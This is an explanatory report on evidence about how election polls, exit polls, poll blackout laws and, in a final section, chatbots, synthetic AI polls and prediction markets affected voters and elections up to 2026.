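A poll taken before a vote is much less certain than a count, but Bursztyn and colleagues found evidence that close polls raise turnout. They studied Switzerland, where citizens vote several times a year on policy proposals. The public broadcaster usually publishes its last national poll 11 days before the vote, when people have their ballots at home and many have already returned them. In the canton of Geneva, about 90% of voters return their ballots by post, and officials record how many arrive each day. This let the researchers track turnout before and after the release of a poll on 52 occasions between 2001 and 2019.

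Before a poll came out, ballots arrived at about the same rate whether or not it was going to show a close race. If the poll was one standard deviation closer, with the trailing side on about 46% instead of 38%, an extra 0.4% of the people who had not yet voted did so on each of the three days after it came out. About 4.6% of them voted on an average day, so the increase was nearly a tenth.

The issue was the same before and after each poll's release, so its importance can't explain the change in turnout, even though important issues tend to attract both close polls and high turnout. Advertising can't explain the first reactions either, because Switzerland bans political advertisements on television and radio, and newspaper advertisements increased only on the third day after a close poll.

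The evidence that total turnout rose is weaker. After the third day the estimates stay positive, but none is significant on its own, and the test for an overall increase falls just short of the usual standard (p = 0.09). Some of the extra voters may only have posted their ballots sooner. If none of them would otherwise have voted, turnout rose by about 1.2 percentage points for a poll whose margin was 15 points smaller. At that rate, the American postcards, whose polls differed by 7.4 points, should have raised turnout by about 0.6 points. The postcard experiment could not rule out an increase of up to 0.8 points, so the two studies don't really conflict.

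Bursztyn and colleagues ran a second test using newspaper coverage. If polls raise turnout by informing people, a close poll should matter more where local newspapers report it more often. Across 26 cantons and 37 referendums, turnout was about 0.5 percentage points higher when coverage was one standard deviation heavier and the poll one standard deviation closer. Because editors might give close polls more space where readers already care about the issue, the researchers also counted only reports in newspapers that sell mainly in another canton, whose editors presumably have other readers in mind. The estimate fell to about 0.4 points.

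A third test uses the start of regular national polling in 1998. Before then, people had to judge from those around them how close a referendum was, which works only in a municipality that usually votes like the country as a whole. Polls should therefore make the most difference in untypical municipalities. Before polls, when a referendum was one standard deviation closer, turnout was 1.7 points higher in typical municipalities but only 0.7 points higher in untypical ones. Once there were polls, the increases were 2.5 points in typical municipalities and 2.7 in untypical ones. Anything else that brought national news to these places after 1998, such as the internet, could have produced the same pattern.

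### Who gains from a close poll

The Swiss researchers couldn't see how individuals voted, so they compared municipalities to find out which side gained from the extra turnout. They estimated support for the trailing side from the votes for the parties backing it at the previous parliamentary election. Suppose one municipality gave those parties 20 points more than another in the same canton. When a poll was one standard deviation closer, turnout in the first rose by 0.25 points relative to the second, and the gap in the trailing side's vote share widened by 1.3 points. The turnout figure is significant only at the 10% level.

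Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that close polls bring out supporters of the trailing side. But the referendums with close polls may also be the ones where people vote along party lines. Places that favour the trailing side's parties would then give that side more votes even without published polls.

The researchers used these estimates to recalculate the results of 57 referendums as if the polls had been different. First they gave every referendum a poll of average closeness, about 61% to 39%, and three results changed. Then they made every poll one standard deviation closer, stopping at a tie, and four others changed.

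| Proposal | "Yes" in the real poll | "Yes" in the vote | "Yes" in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Polls of average closeness* | | | |
| Action against abuse of asylum, 2002 | 53.75% | 49.91% | 54.45% |
| Limits on immigration, 2014 | 46.24% | 50.33% | 48.63% |
| Pension reform, 2017 | 53.68% | 47.31% | 50.24% |
| *Closer polls* | | | |
| Army law, 2001 | 59.49% | 50.99% | 48.74% |
| Corporate tax reform, 2008 | 59.74% | 50.53% | 48.28% |
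| Expulsion of foreign criminals, 2010 | 55.67% | 52.91% | 49.97% |
| Limits on second homes, 2012 | 58.43% | 50.63% | 47.16% |

The asylum vote shows why such a reaction would be awkward for a forecaster. The real poll put "yes" ahead, but "no" narrowly won. If the estimates are right, a poll that overstated support for "yes" at 61% would have produced a "yes" vote of 54.45%. That poll would have missed the final share by more than the real poll did, but it would have predicted the right winner.

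The simulations need the total response to a close poll in each municipality, but comparing municipalities within a canton shows only how much more some respond than others. The researchers therefore assume that a municipality with no support for the trailing side's parties doesn't respond at all. The changes in the table are also large. Dividing the change in the vote by the change in the poll gives a k of between about 0.2 and 0.6, compared with 0.14 in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment on policies, in which everyone had just read the figure. Some of these referendums were so close that a much smaller effect could have decided them, but the table doesn't establish that polls decided them.

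British elections allow a similar comparison between places. Voters see national polls but elect a local member of parliament, often in a seat that one party is almost certain to win. Alabrese and Fetzer studied the general elections from 1983 to 2017 in *Opinion Polls, Turnout and the Demand for Safe Seats* (2024). They measured a seat's safety by the gap between the Conservative and Labour vote shares at the previous election, divided by their sum. A seat that split 60% to 20% scores 40/80, or 0.5, and one that split 45% to 40% scores about 0.06.

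Lopsided national polls lowered turnout, most of all in safe seats and close to election day. This makes sense if people vote both to choose their own representative and to influence who governs. In a safe seat the first reason is already weak, and a lopsided national poll removes the second. A party that was behind nationally also did better in its strongholds, where its supporters stayed with it while its opponents' votes split among several parties.

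There were only nine elections, and national polls may be lopsided in years that are unusual in other ways, so Alabrese and Fetzer also used a household survey that interviews people on random dates. Just before general elections, people's interest in politics varied in a similar way with the national polls and the safety of their seat.

Parties and their allies may be trying to exploit these reactions. In the last week of British campaigns, polls in Conservative-leaning newspapers put the Conservatives 1.5 points lower than polls published elsewhere. Alabrese and Fetzer suggest a worrying poll could help bring out Conservative voters. The gap may also exist just because the newspapers hired different pollsters.

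### Why the leader gained in some countries and not in others

The studies generally show that fewer people vote when a race looks decided. Their results seem to conflict on who benefits, since the leader gained in France and Brazil and the trailing side gained in Switzerland. Part of this conflict comes from terminology. Bursztyn and colleagues call their finding an underdog effect, but they compared sides that were narrowly behind with sides that were far behind. The trailing side did better when it polled at 46% than when it polled at 38%. In the terms of the worked example, a higher p led to a higher V, so k was positive, as in a bandwagon effect.

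This holds only up to 50%. Just above that, the other side is narrowly behind, and its supporters turn out instead. Taken literally, the Swiss estimates imply a reaction function that drops suddenly at 50%, as in the seat where the party sends volunteers only if it is losing. In an evenly divided referendum, every forecast might then be wrong about the winner. Since all 57 referendums had polls, we can't tell from the estimates whether the trailing side did better than it would have without a poll.

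The certainty of the information probably matters too. A Swiss voter whose side has 46% in a poll knows that the poll may be wrong and that their side still has 11 days to win. A Haddad supporter in a Brazilian queue knew that nearly half the votes had been counted and that Haddad was 23 points behind. Once nothing can change the result, the loser's supporters have no practical reason to make an extra effort. The remaining motives, such as wanting to vote for a winner or trusting the majority's judgement, mostly favour the leader.

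But certainty alone doesn't necessarily make people switch. Morton had earlier run laboratory elections with Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey in which three people voted one after another. Those who voted later abstained more often, sometimes even when their votes could have decided the result, but they did not ignore their own information to follow the leader.

Voters' options also differed across the three countries. In Brazil nobody could join the queue after closing time, so supporters of the trailing candidate who had stayed at home could no longer vote. Those already in the queue could only vote as planned, switch their vote or leave. Voters in Geneva had more than a week to post a ballot they might otherwise have thrown away. The Swiss study was therefore well placed to detect a surge in turnout for the losing side, which a study like the Brazilian one could hardly do.

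The last difference is between candidates and issues. A poll can be evidence of a candidate's competence. Swiss voters receive the arguments for and against each proposal by post, and the parties publish recommendations, so voters have less to learn from a poll. This can only be part of the explanation, because Rothschild and Malhotra's participants also followed polls on policies.

The three countries differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. With daily records of postal votes in an election between candidates, researchers could see whether a poll that shows a close race brings out the trailing candidate's supporters, as it seems to in Geneva, or whether voters follow the leader when the choice is between people.

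## Bans on publishing polls: reasons, court rulings and effects

A poll blackout is a legal ban on publishing polls for a set period before or during a vote. Some countries ban only exit polls, and only until voting ends. Others also ban ordinary opinion polls for days or weeks beforehand. Governments less often change the voting schedule instead of restricting publication. In 2005 France had its western territories vote a day early so that voters there would not know the winner before they voted.

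### What the laws forbid

*Laws and Regulations Restricting the Publication of Electoral Opinion Polls* (2003), a study by OSCE/ODIHR, the elections office of a European security organisation, describes the rules in 16 countries. The table covers six of those countries and New Zealand, whose rules the Associated Press described in *The final day of voting begins in New Zealand's election* (2026).

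| Country | Opinion polls | Exit polls while people are voting |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2003) | No ban | No ban |
| South Africa (2003) | No ban | Ban |
| United Kingdom (2003) | No ban | Ban |
| New Zealand (2026) | Ban on election day | Ban |
| France (2003) | Ban on the day before the vote | Ban |
| Italy (2003) | Ban for the last 15 days | Ban |
| Singapore (2003) | Ban for the whole campaign | Ban |

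On election day, New Zealand bans publishing anything that might influence a vote, including polls and comments on the likely result, with fines of up to 20,000 New Zealand dollars. In Montenegro, according to the ACE Project's *Regulating Coverage of Opinion Polls*, state-owned media may not publish the results of previous elections on voting day. Bulgaria had a 14-day ban on new polls in 2003. In October 2026, the Bulgarian newspaper *Duma* reminded readers in *Day of Reflection* that nobody could announce poll results on the day before the presidential election.

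In their latest worldwide survey, WAPOR and ESOMAR (2023), the international associations of pollsters and market researchers, asked 200 experts about 157 countries. They found that 46% of the countries had a blackout on opinion polls, 34% had none, and 15% did not permit election polls at all. In *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World*, Frankovic and Jodice (2024) report that bans were most common in Latin America (79% of countries) and Europe (65%). About half of the Latin American bans lasted a week or more, compared with fewer than one in five in Europe. Thirteen countries had bans of at least two weeks.

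Poll blackouts spread for three decades, from 20% of countries in 1984 to 45% in 2002 (30 of 66 countries) and 55% in 2017. Among countries with election polls, the share with a blackout then fell slightly, from 58% in 2017 to 52% in 2023. Among all surveyed countries it fell further, from 55% to 45%, because the 2023 survey covered about 20 countries without election polls, compared with about 7 in 2017. Among countries in both surveys, Frankovic and Jodice found little change outside Latin America. They planned the next survey for 2026.

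Pre-election blackouts on publishing polls ranged from 1 to 150 days in 2017, with a median of 4.5, according to WAPOR's *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2017*. Bans on publishing exit polls during voting were more common than these blackouts. In 2002, 59 of the 66 countries surveyed allowed pollsters to conduct exit polls, but 41 of those 59 banned publication until all voting had ended.

Some governments require pollsters to explain their methods. In July 2026 Israel's election committee reminded pollsters and news organisations that they had to submit the questions and results of every published poll. *To Prevent Manipulation* (Ettinger, 2026) reports that the purpose is to check that polls don't mislead the public. The duty applies in the 90 days before the vote. *Starting Tomorrow* (Israel, 2026) explains that pollsters have 24 hours to comply and that the committee posts the details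 on its website.

### Reasons for a ban, and objections

Critics often complain that polls distort the vote instead of just reporting opinion. OSCE/ODIHR notes that polls can be manipulated through the questions, the sample or the timing. Experiments partly support the complaint. Rothschild and Malhotra's respondents moved towards whatever figure they saw, and in the laboratory a biased selection of polls misled voters even when they knew it was biased. But debates, endorsements and advertisements also change votes, and few people would ban them for that. Supporters of a ban on polls therefore need a further reason, such as the harm done by false figures.

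Canada's government defended its former three-day ban by arguing that nobody has time to answer a false poll published just before the vote. In the worked example, a poll that was 2.5 points too low made candidate A lose the election, whereas a week of accurate polls might have reversed its effect. However, a ban also blocks the best answer to a false poll, which is a better poll. Someone who wants to mislead voters can publish a false poll on the last legal day. Rivals then have three days to dispute the figures, but no pollster can publish new ones.

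Another reason for bans is that everyone should vote with the same information. This applies mainly to exit polls, since people who vote in the morning can't know what an exit poll will report in the afternoon, but it also applies to opinion polls where early voting is common. New Zealanders could vote from 26 October 2026, and by the Thursday before election day more than 1.6 million of nearly 3.8 million enrolled voters had done so. The ban on opinion polls covered only election day, a Saturday, so someone who voted on the Friday could use polls that came out after others had voted. A ban that gave everyone the same polls would have to last almost two weeks.

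Economists have offered a less familiar argument for bans. In models by Goeree and Großer and by Taylor and Yildirim, which Andersen and Jensen (2010) summarise in *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout*, supporters of the more popular side learn from a poll that they can safely stay at home, while supporters of the other side turn out more. The majority's choice then wins less often and more people spend time and effort on voting, which leaves society worse off. In Großer and Schram's laboratory elections, however, polls tended to help majorities, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

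The main legal objection is that a ban restricts free expression and the public's right to receive information. Frankovic and Jodice point out that people in multiparty elections use polls to vote strategically, and that polls let people check what politicians say about public opinion. A long ban can leave strategic voters relying on outdated polls. Suppose the last legal poll has A on 40%, B on 32% and C on 28%, and C overtakes B during the blackout. Voters who want to keep A out may still switch to B, although C now has the better chance of beating A.

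A publication ban also leaves parties, banks and wealthy donors free to pay for polls and keep the results private, so voters who depend on newspapers know less than the people trying to persuade them.

### How courts have ruled

In *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the country's three-day ban by five votes to three. Two lower courts had upheld it. The majority accepted that protecting voters from misleading late polls was an important aim and that the ban was rationally connected to it. But it found that the government had not shown that the harm was widespread or that Canadian voters were especially easy to manipulate. The government also hadn't explained why it didn't choose a milder measure, such as making newspapers publish details of a poll's methods.

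The majority said that the government "cannot take the most uninformed and naïve voter as the standard". It also called the idea that voters needed protection from such information "gravely insulting", a phrase that *Horse race of another kind* (1999), a commentary on the case, quotes with approval. The dissenting judges would have kept the ban, and cited Ansolabehere and Iyengar's experiments on how polls affect voters. The decision therefore depended partly on evidence, and stronger proof of harm could have changed the balance. In 2000 Parliament passed a narrower law, which bans the publication of new polls only on polling day and requires the first publisher to name the sponsor, the dates and the margin of error.

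From 1977, France banned the publication of opinion polls in the week before each round of voting. In 1997 several newspapers broke the law or told readers where to find results online, and the polling regulator prosecuted them. The case reached the Cour de Cassation, a supreme court, which held that the law violated the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The French Senate then studied the ban and objected that it let journalists use poll results in their reporting while hiding those results from readers. The Senate also thought that satellite television and the internet had made a week-long ban unworkable. In February 2002 a new law shortened the ban to 24 hours but kept the ban on exit polls.

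In November 2012, Hungary's parliament passed an election law that banned polls for the last six days of the campaign. Before signing it, the president asked the Constitutional Court to review the law, arguing that the ban violated freedom of expression and of the press and citing a 2007 ruling by the court. In *Decision 1/2013. (I. 7.) AB* (2013), the court found the ban unconstitutional, along with several limits on political advertising. Reuters (2013) quotes the court as calling some of the law's campaign rules "severely disproportionate".

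Slovakia's parliament tried to lengthen its ban on publishing polls from 14 days to 50. The president challenged the change, and the Constitutional Court suspended it in December 2019, ten weeks before a parliamentary election. Newspapers could therefore still publish polls until 14 days before the vote (The Slovak Spectator, *50-day moratorium will not apply in the upcoming election*, 2019). The court later ruled that the 50-day ban violated the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights (Botiková, *Extending election moratorium to 50 days defined as unconstitutional*).

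These rulings don't establish how long a ban may be. Courts rejected a three-day ban in Canada, a six-day ban in Hungary and a seven-day ban in France, while Slovakia returned to a 14-day ban. Each court judged whether the restriction was justified in its own country. None of the four disputes was about a separate ban on exit polls. In 1999 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, said that any ban on opinion polls must respect freedom of expression, but that countries may consider forbidding the media to report exit polls until all polling stations have closed.

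India's legal dispute was over who had the power to impose a ban. In 1998 its Election Commission banned newspapers and broadcasters from publishing opinion or exit polls from two days before voting began until it ended. Many ignored a similar ban in 1999, and the commission took them to court. The Supreme Court ruled that the commission had exceeded its powers, and doubted that a ban could work when international and online media were available. The commission withdrew its guidelines. A decade later, parliament banned exit polls.

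### India before and after its exit-poll ban

The Indian law, which took effect in February 2010, bans exit polls until every phase of an election is over. Large states often vote in phases spread over weeks, so before the ban, voters in later phases could see exit polls from earlier ones. In a state election held on a single day, exit polls come too late to affect anyone's vote. Chatterjee and Kamal (2019), in *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon?*, used this difference between phased and single-day elections to estimate the effect of the ban. Their method, like that of the French overseas study, is difference-in-differences.

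For state elections, they compared Bihar, which voted in phases just after the ban began, with three states that had voted on a single day in October 2009, using two elections in each state. For national elections from 1998 to 2014, they compared states that always voted in phases with states that always voted on one day. The table gives the estimated effect of the ban in percentage points, before and after adjusting for characteristics such as population and literacy.

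| Candidate's place in the constituency | State elections, unadjusted | State elections, adjusted | National elections, unadjusted | National elections, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| Runner-up | −2.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| All others | +1.8 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −4.8 |

Chatterjee and Kamal conclude that hiding exit polls helped front-runners, and that publishing them had therefore produced an underdog effect. The adjusted figures fit this interpretation, although the French overseas study pointed towards the opposite, a bandwagon effect. But the state figures depend heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the winner gains almost nothing and the minor candidates do better under the ban. The state comparison also covers only eight elections, which is very little data for separating the effect of a ban from those of population, sex ratio, literacy and urban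 employment.

Bihar is also the only state in that comparison to have voted after the ban. Anything else that changed its politics between the two elections, such as a popular government, would look like an effect of the ban. Constituency boundaries were also redrawn in 2008, which makes the elections harder to compare.

The national comparison has more states, but 2014 is its only election after the ban. Narendra Modi's party won a large victory that year, and if it did especially well in the big states that vote in phases, winners' shares would have risen there even without the ban. The control group is also questionable, because a state that votes on one day in a national election may vote after other states have finished, so its voters could have seen exit polls from elsewhere.

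A more awkward problem is that Chatterjee and Kamal count 1998 as an election without a ban, yet they also describe the commission's order forbidding exit polls throughout the voting that year. If newspapers obeyed, the study's "before" period began with a ban. The researchers report that vote shares in the two groups of states followed similar paths before 2010, which supports their method in general. But if a ban adds 3.5 points to the winner's share, 1998 should look different from the next three elections.

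Even a reliable rise in the winner's share would not show an underdog effect. The researchers measured the share of whoever won each constituency. Indian exit polls usually predict each party's total seats, so a constituency's winner may belong to the party that was behind in those polls. To detect an underdog effect, the researchers would need to track the vote of the party that led in the exit polls.

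The study's other results are inconclusive. After adjustment, the ban appears to have raised turnout by 4.7 points in state elections, but its estimated effect in national elections is −0.9 points and not significant. Under the ban, about two more candidates stood in each constituency in state elections and about two fewer in national ones. Comparing phases within a state would be a better test. Voters in the first phase had no exit polls to see even without the ban, so it should have changed the results only in later phases. Chatterjee and Kamal instead treated every constituency in a multi-phase state as affected.

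### The leak of 2017

French media may not publish exit polls before 8 p.m., when the last polling stations close, but Belgian and Swiss media do. During the second round of the 2017 presidential election, between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, Belgian media published surveys that they attributed to four unnamed pollsters. These covered people who had voted or intended to vote (Fortune, 2017). They came out at an unusual time and left unusually little doubt about the winner.

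*Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections* (Grillo and Raiber, 2024) estimated how many people stayed at home because of the leak. It compared how turnout changed over the day with how it changed in the first round, then compared that difference with the difference between rounds in other years. Comparing only turnout before and after the leak would not work, because fewer people may vote in the evening anyway.

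Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of the electorate voting after the time of the leak was 4 points lower in the second round of 2017 than in the first, and that the same gap in 2022 was 2.9 points. This method, called triple differences, would attribute only the 1.1-point difference to the leak. It removes the effect of whatever usually lowers evening turnout in a second round, but it fails if something else made the evening of the 2017 second round unusual.

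The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison used. In their 2022 working paper, Grillo and Raiber found that turnout fell by around 3 to 4 points after the polls came out, but acknowledged similar trends in earlier elections. The published estimate, which uses 2022 for comparison, is 1.1 points, so most of the original drop may have been the usual second-round pattern. The effect was stronger near the Belgian border, where people are more likely to follow Belgian news, which supports the view that the leak caused some of the drop.

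The 2022 election is an imperfect comparison, however, because Belgian media leaked polls that year too. The International Business Times reported that the newspaper La Libre and the public broadcaster RTBF had put Macron on 55% to 58% with hours of voting left in the big cities. If that leak also kept people at home, subtracting the 2022 pattern removes part of the effect Grillo and Raiber wanted to measure, and the true effect in 2017 could be more than 1.1 points. It could also be less, if disappointed supporters of candidates who lost in the first round were especially likely to skip the evening vote in 2017.

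A 1.1-point drop in turnout across the whole electorate would be a large effect among the people who could still react. If a tenth of the electorate had been planning to vote after the leak, about one in nine of them stayed at home. Grillo and Raiber also found suggestive evidence of an underdog effect that cut Macron's winning margin by up to a point, but he won by more than 30 points, so this did not change who became president.

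### Did an exit poll save a Danish referendum?

A rise in turnout after an exit poll can be just as hard to interpret. On 7 June 2009, Danes voted on whether a first-born daughter should inherit the throne ahead of a younger son. The change needed a majority of the votes, which was expected, and the support of at least 40% of all eligible voters. That afternoon the channel TV2 published an exit poll predicting that only 37.9% of eligible voters would support it. Turnout then rose, and the final share was 45.1%.

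Many Danes concluded that the exit poll had saved the proposal by alarming its supporters. One newspaper made this claim in a front-page headline, and a political scientist told the paper that the prospect of a "no" had made more people vote. The Social Democrats proposed banning exit polls until voting ended. If these observers were right, the forecast prevented the outcome it predicted.

Andersen and Jensen argue that this conclusion could well be wrong because it compares the final result with the wrong alternative. The rise shows that more people voted than would have if everyone had carried on as they had before the poll came out. But people who expect an exit poll may change their behaviour before it appears, so the rise doesn't show what would have happened without one.

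In the model, an exit poll can raise or lower early voting, and its overall effect on turnout is ambiguous. Suppose a proposal has two supporters and needs one vote to pass. Each would prefer that the other vote. If they expect an exit poll, both may wait until the afternoon to see whether the other has already voted. Turnout then rises after the poll, but one of them might have voted in the morning without it. If the proposal needs both votes, a supporter may instead have a reason to vote early, because the exit poll will show the other supporter that the proposal can pass.

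It is hard to know how many Danes voted because of TV2's exit poll. The exit poll may also have underestimated turnout. A Gallup poll a week earlier had put support at 40.2% of eligible voters, nearly five points too low. But that poll could have alarmed supporters too, since it put the proposal barely above the threshold. A clean test would need similar places voting on the same day, some with exit polls and some without.

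### Ways round a ban

French newspapers began to defy or get round the ban as soon as they had websites. In 1997, Le Parisien and another paper printed polls during the week it covered. Libération put its results online, with a link to the Tribune de Genève in Switzerland, and France Soir published a poll before the second round. The ACE Project notes that people had respected the law for many years until then. In 2007, so many French people looked for exit polls on Swiss and Belgian newspaper sites that several crashed.

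The French ban creates this foreign audience. Grillo and Raiber note in a working paper that Belgian and Swiss media profit from a rule that silences their French competitors. The ban may also lower the quality of what voters read. In 2022 France's eight main polling companies promised not to publish exit polls before voting ended, and the polling watchdog warned that any purported exit poll was at best a rumour. Readers of the leaks couldn't check who had conducted the polls or how, whereas a legal exit poll would at least have carried the pollster's name.

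Prediction markets offer another way around these bans. A market price doesn't fit Indian law's definition of an exit poll, "an opinion survey respecting how electors have voted", but it can reveal the same information. Suppose a trader learns from a private exit poll that A is well ahead and buys contracts on A at 60 cents, pushing the price to 80. Anyone who sees the new price has good reason to think that A is winning, although nobody has published a poll. A national election authority would find a foreign market even harder to control.

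A broader law, such as New Zealand's ban on comments about likely election outcomes, might apply to a newspaper that reported these prices on election day. But that ban also covers bumper stickers and profile pictures on social media, and few countries would accept such a wide restriction for more than a day. A price also gives less precise information than a poll, because readers can't tell whether a trader knew something or was only guessing.

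### Private polls and campaign spending

Even if nobody evades a ban on publishing polls, candidates can still commission their own. Dana Sisak, an economist writing for Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes a campaign model she developed with Philipp Denter in which such private polls matter. Two equally skilled candidates start with equal support, and random events then help or hurt them. Without polls, neither knows who is ahead, so both have the same reason to spend money.

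With a poll, however, the leader can expect extra spending to widen the gap in the next poll, which makes the rest of the campaign less intense and cheaper. The trailing candidate can expect extra spending to narrow the gap, which has the opposite effect. The leader therefore spends more and tends to pull further ahead, even if no voter cares about polls.

The result can reverse in a close race where money is effective, because the trailing candidate may spend heavily to overtake the leader and discourage the leader from responding. Trailing candidates also have more reason to spend in a polarised electorate if they care about vote share as well as winning. Polls can also do some good in the model, because candidates waste less money on a race they know is lopsided.

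Sisak infers that a government worried about these effects would have to limit campaign spending as well as ban polls. This is reasonable, but the model as Sisak describes it gives both candidates the same information. Under a real ban, one party may be able to afford weekly polls and the other none. In Croydon Central, the Conservative campaign raised more money after public polls had shown it behind. If publication had been banned, it would have known to do this only if it had its own polls. A ban might therefore help rich parties more than public polls help the candidates who are ahead.

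### What a blackout can achieve

Voters can still react during a ban to the last poll they saw. In the formula from the worked example, V = s + k(p − 0.5), p then stays at the last published figure. Suppose k is 0.2, the last legal poll puts A on 54%, and s, the share A would win without any poll, falls to 51% during the blackout. If voters still react to the old figure, A wins 51.8%. With an accurate new poll, A would win 51.25%. The ban therefore more than triples A's gain from the bandwagon effect, from 0.25 to 0.8 percentage points.

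A ban can help when the late poll would have been badly wrong. Suppose A's support stays at 51% and the last legal poll reported it correctly, but someone plans to publish a false figure of 44% the day before the vote. A would get 49.8% and lose without a ban, but would get 51.2% and win with one.

These examples favour short bans. A one-day ban is enough to stop a false poll on the eve of the vote, while a month-long ban gives opinion much more time to move away from the last published figure. If people quickly forget old polls, a long ban distorts the vote less, but it still leaves voters without recent information for strategic voting. Disclosure rules, like those in Canada and Israel, can help readers judge a poll at any point in the campaign, but only if they or the journalists they rely on read the details.

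There is a stronger case for banning exit polls while people are voting. Such a ban lasts hours, or weeks where voting takes place in phases, and it withholds information that the first voters could not have had anyway. The French overseas study also gives good reason to think that news of a winner keeps people at home. Leaks make the ban less effective but not useless. Announcing the result lowered turnout in the western territories by about 10 points, whereas the Belgian leak of 2017 seems to have lowered it on the mainland by a point or a few. The ban doesn't explain the whole difference, because the leak reached people later in the day and was less certain. But many French voters probably never saw the leaked figures, and far more would have if the evening news had been free to report them.

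## AI predictors and prediction markets in the 2026 elections, and lessons for deployment

Blackout laws target pollsters, newspapers and broadcasters. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters could also ask a chatbot who was ahead or look up the odds on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets that had become popular since the 2024 presidential election. Chatbots and markets both spread misleading figures in 2026, but nobody has shown that these figures changed how anyone voted.

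### Invented polls in chatbots' answers

On 20 October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) traces how its polls had spread by then. Wedgewood released its first poll in June, on a Senate primary in Louisiana, and then a series of polls on the general election. The New York Times, Decision Desk HQ and other aggregators, which collect and average polls, picked them up. Wedgewood made the admission after another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, examined its raw data and asked for comment. Decision Desk HQ then removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages. According to *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026), the firm called its work an "experimental project" meant to show the "vulnerabilities" of the polling industry.

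The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good was already recording what chatbots told voters. With the consultancy Dewey Square Group, it chose common voter questions from Google's autocomplete data and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and ordinary Google Search. The questions covered 63 competitive races for the House, the Senate and governor. Between 24 July and 20 October the researchers collected 151,872 answers, of which 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll. Those answers concerned 15 of the races. Copilot produced 298 of them, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147 and Gemini 13.

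The 869 answers are about 0.6% of the total, but the share was higher in the affected races, since most races had no Wedgewood figures in their answers. Of 122 answers about Georgia's races, 34 presented the Wedgewood poll as the latest survey. None of the answers the researchers reviewed questioned the pollster.

No answer cited Wedgewood's own website. The figures came through aggregators' poll tables, with 481 answers citing the site 270toWin, 465 citing Pollsmax, and some citing both. Another 97 cited FiftyPlusOne, whose check later exposed the firm. The sample ends on the day of the admission, so it doesn't show how quickly the figures disappeared afterwards.

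A similar case in August did less damage. A new outfit called Median Strategies published invented polls on the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, the governor's race in Nevada and the mayoral race in Los Angeles. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne left the polls out because Median didn't explain who ran the firm or answer their questions. But the Los Angeles mayor, Karen Bass, shared the poll that put her 12 points ahead, then deleted the post when the polls were exposed as fake. A 21-year-old graduate later admitted to running the operation, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026).

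Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, said in August that Median might have passed her screening if it had given plausible answers. Wedgewood's polls did get through. Screening may become harder because aggregators rely partly on a pollster's documents. Morris (2026) points out in *A troubling trend of fake polls* that AI tools make it trivial to fabricate those documents, along with detailed tables of results.

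### Polls with no people

Some researchers openly poll AI instead of people. In these synthetic polls, a language model answers as voters of various ages, places and backgrounds. Such polls are hard to evaluate on past elections because the results may be in the model's training data.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoided this problem by making its forecasts five weeks before the vote. The researchers created 1,000 imaginary voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each would vote. They compared the forecasts with preliminary results and with polling averages from the date of the forecasts.

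| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

About two-thirds of the gap in squared error between the synthetic polls and the polling averages comes from the difference in their average lean. Mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the individual errors around it. For the synthetic polls, 8.3² is roughly 5.7² + 6.0², and for the polling averages, 6.4² is roughly 3.8² + 5.1². The model also understated the differences between groups of voters and did worst with young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

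Verasight sells surveys of people, so it benefits from this result, and a company that sells synthetic polls might have built better ones. But the forecasts date from before the election, so no one could have adjusted them to fit the results. The test also covers only one election, in which a national swing can affect all 14 races.

A different method leaned towards Democrats instead of Republicans. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. They report that this put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead in the 2026 House elections, when the polling average had them 8.7 points ahead. Since the two methods leaned in opposite directions, developers can't fix synthetic polls in general by adding a few points to one party.

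Political parties have also started to consider simulated focus groups. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab explains that language models imitate average behaviour well but are poor at imitating the unusual people who can shift others' opinions. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University worries about a loop in which politicians learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it to the public.

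AI systems can also forecast by weighing polls, news and past results, as a human forecaster would, rather than by imitating voters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests language models on questions about future events, found that the best model still trailed superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Based on the trend, the institute expected models to catch up around November 2026, though with wide uncertainty. Its questions cover many subjects, so a model that matched superforecasters overall might still trail them on a single Senate race. But more accurate AI forecasts would give voters and campaigns more reason to act on them.

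### Betting odds as election news

By 10 August 2026, traders had bet $133 million on the 2026 congressional races, more than the $92.4 million bet on the 2024 races, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026). *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?* (Yoon, 2026) reports that the total for the midterms had passed $220 million by October. The odds also reached people who never bet. CNN named Kalshi its official prediction-market partner, and Dow Jones planned to use Polymarket's data in The Wall Street Journal.

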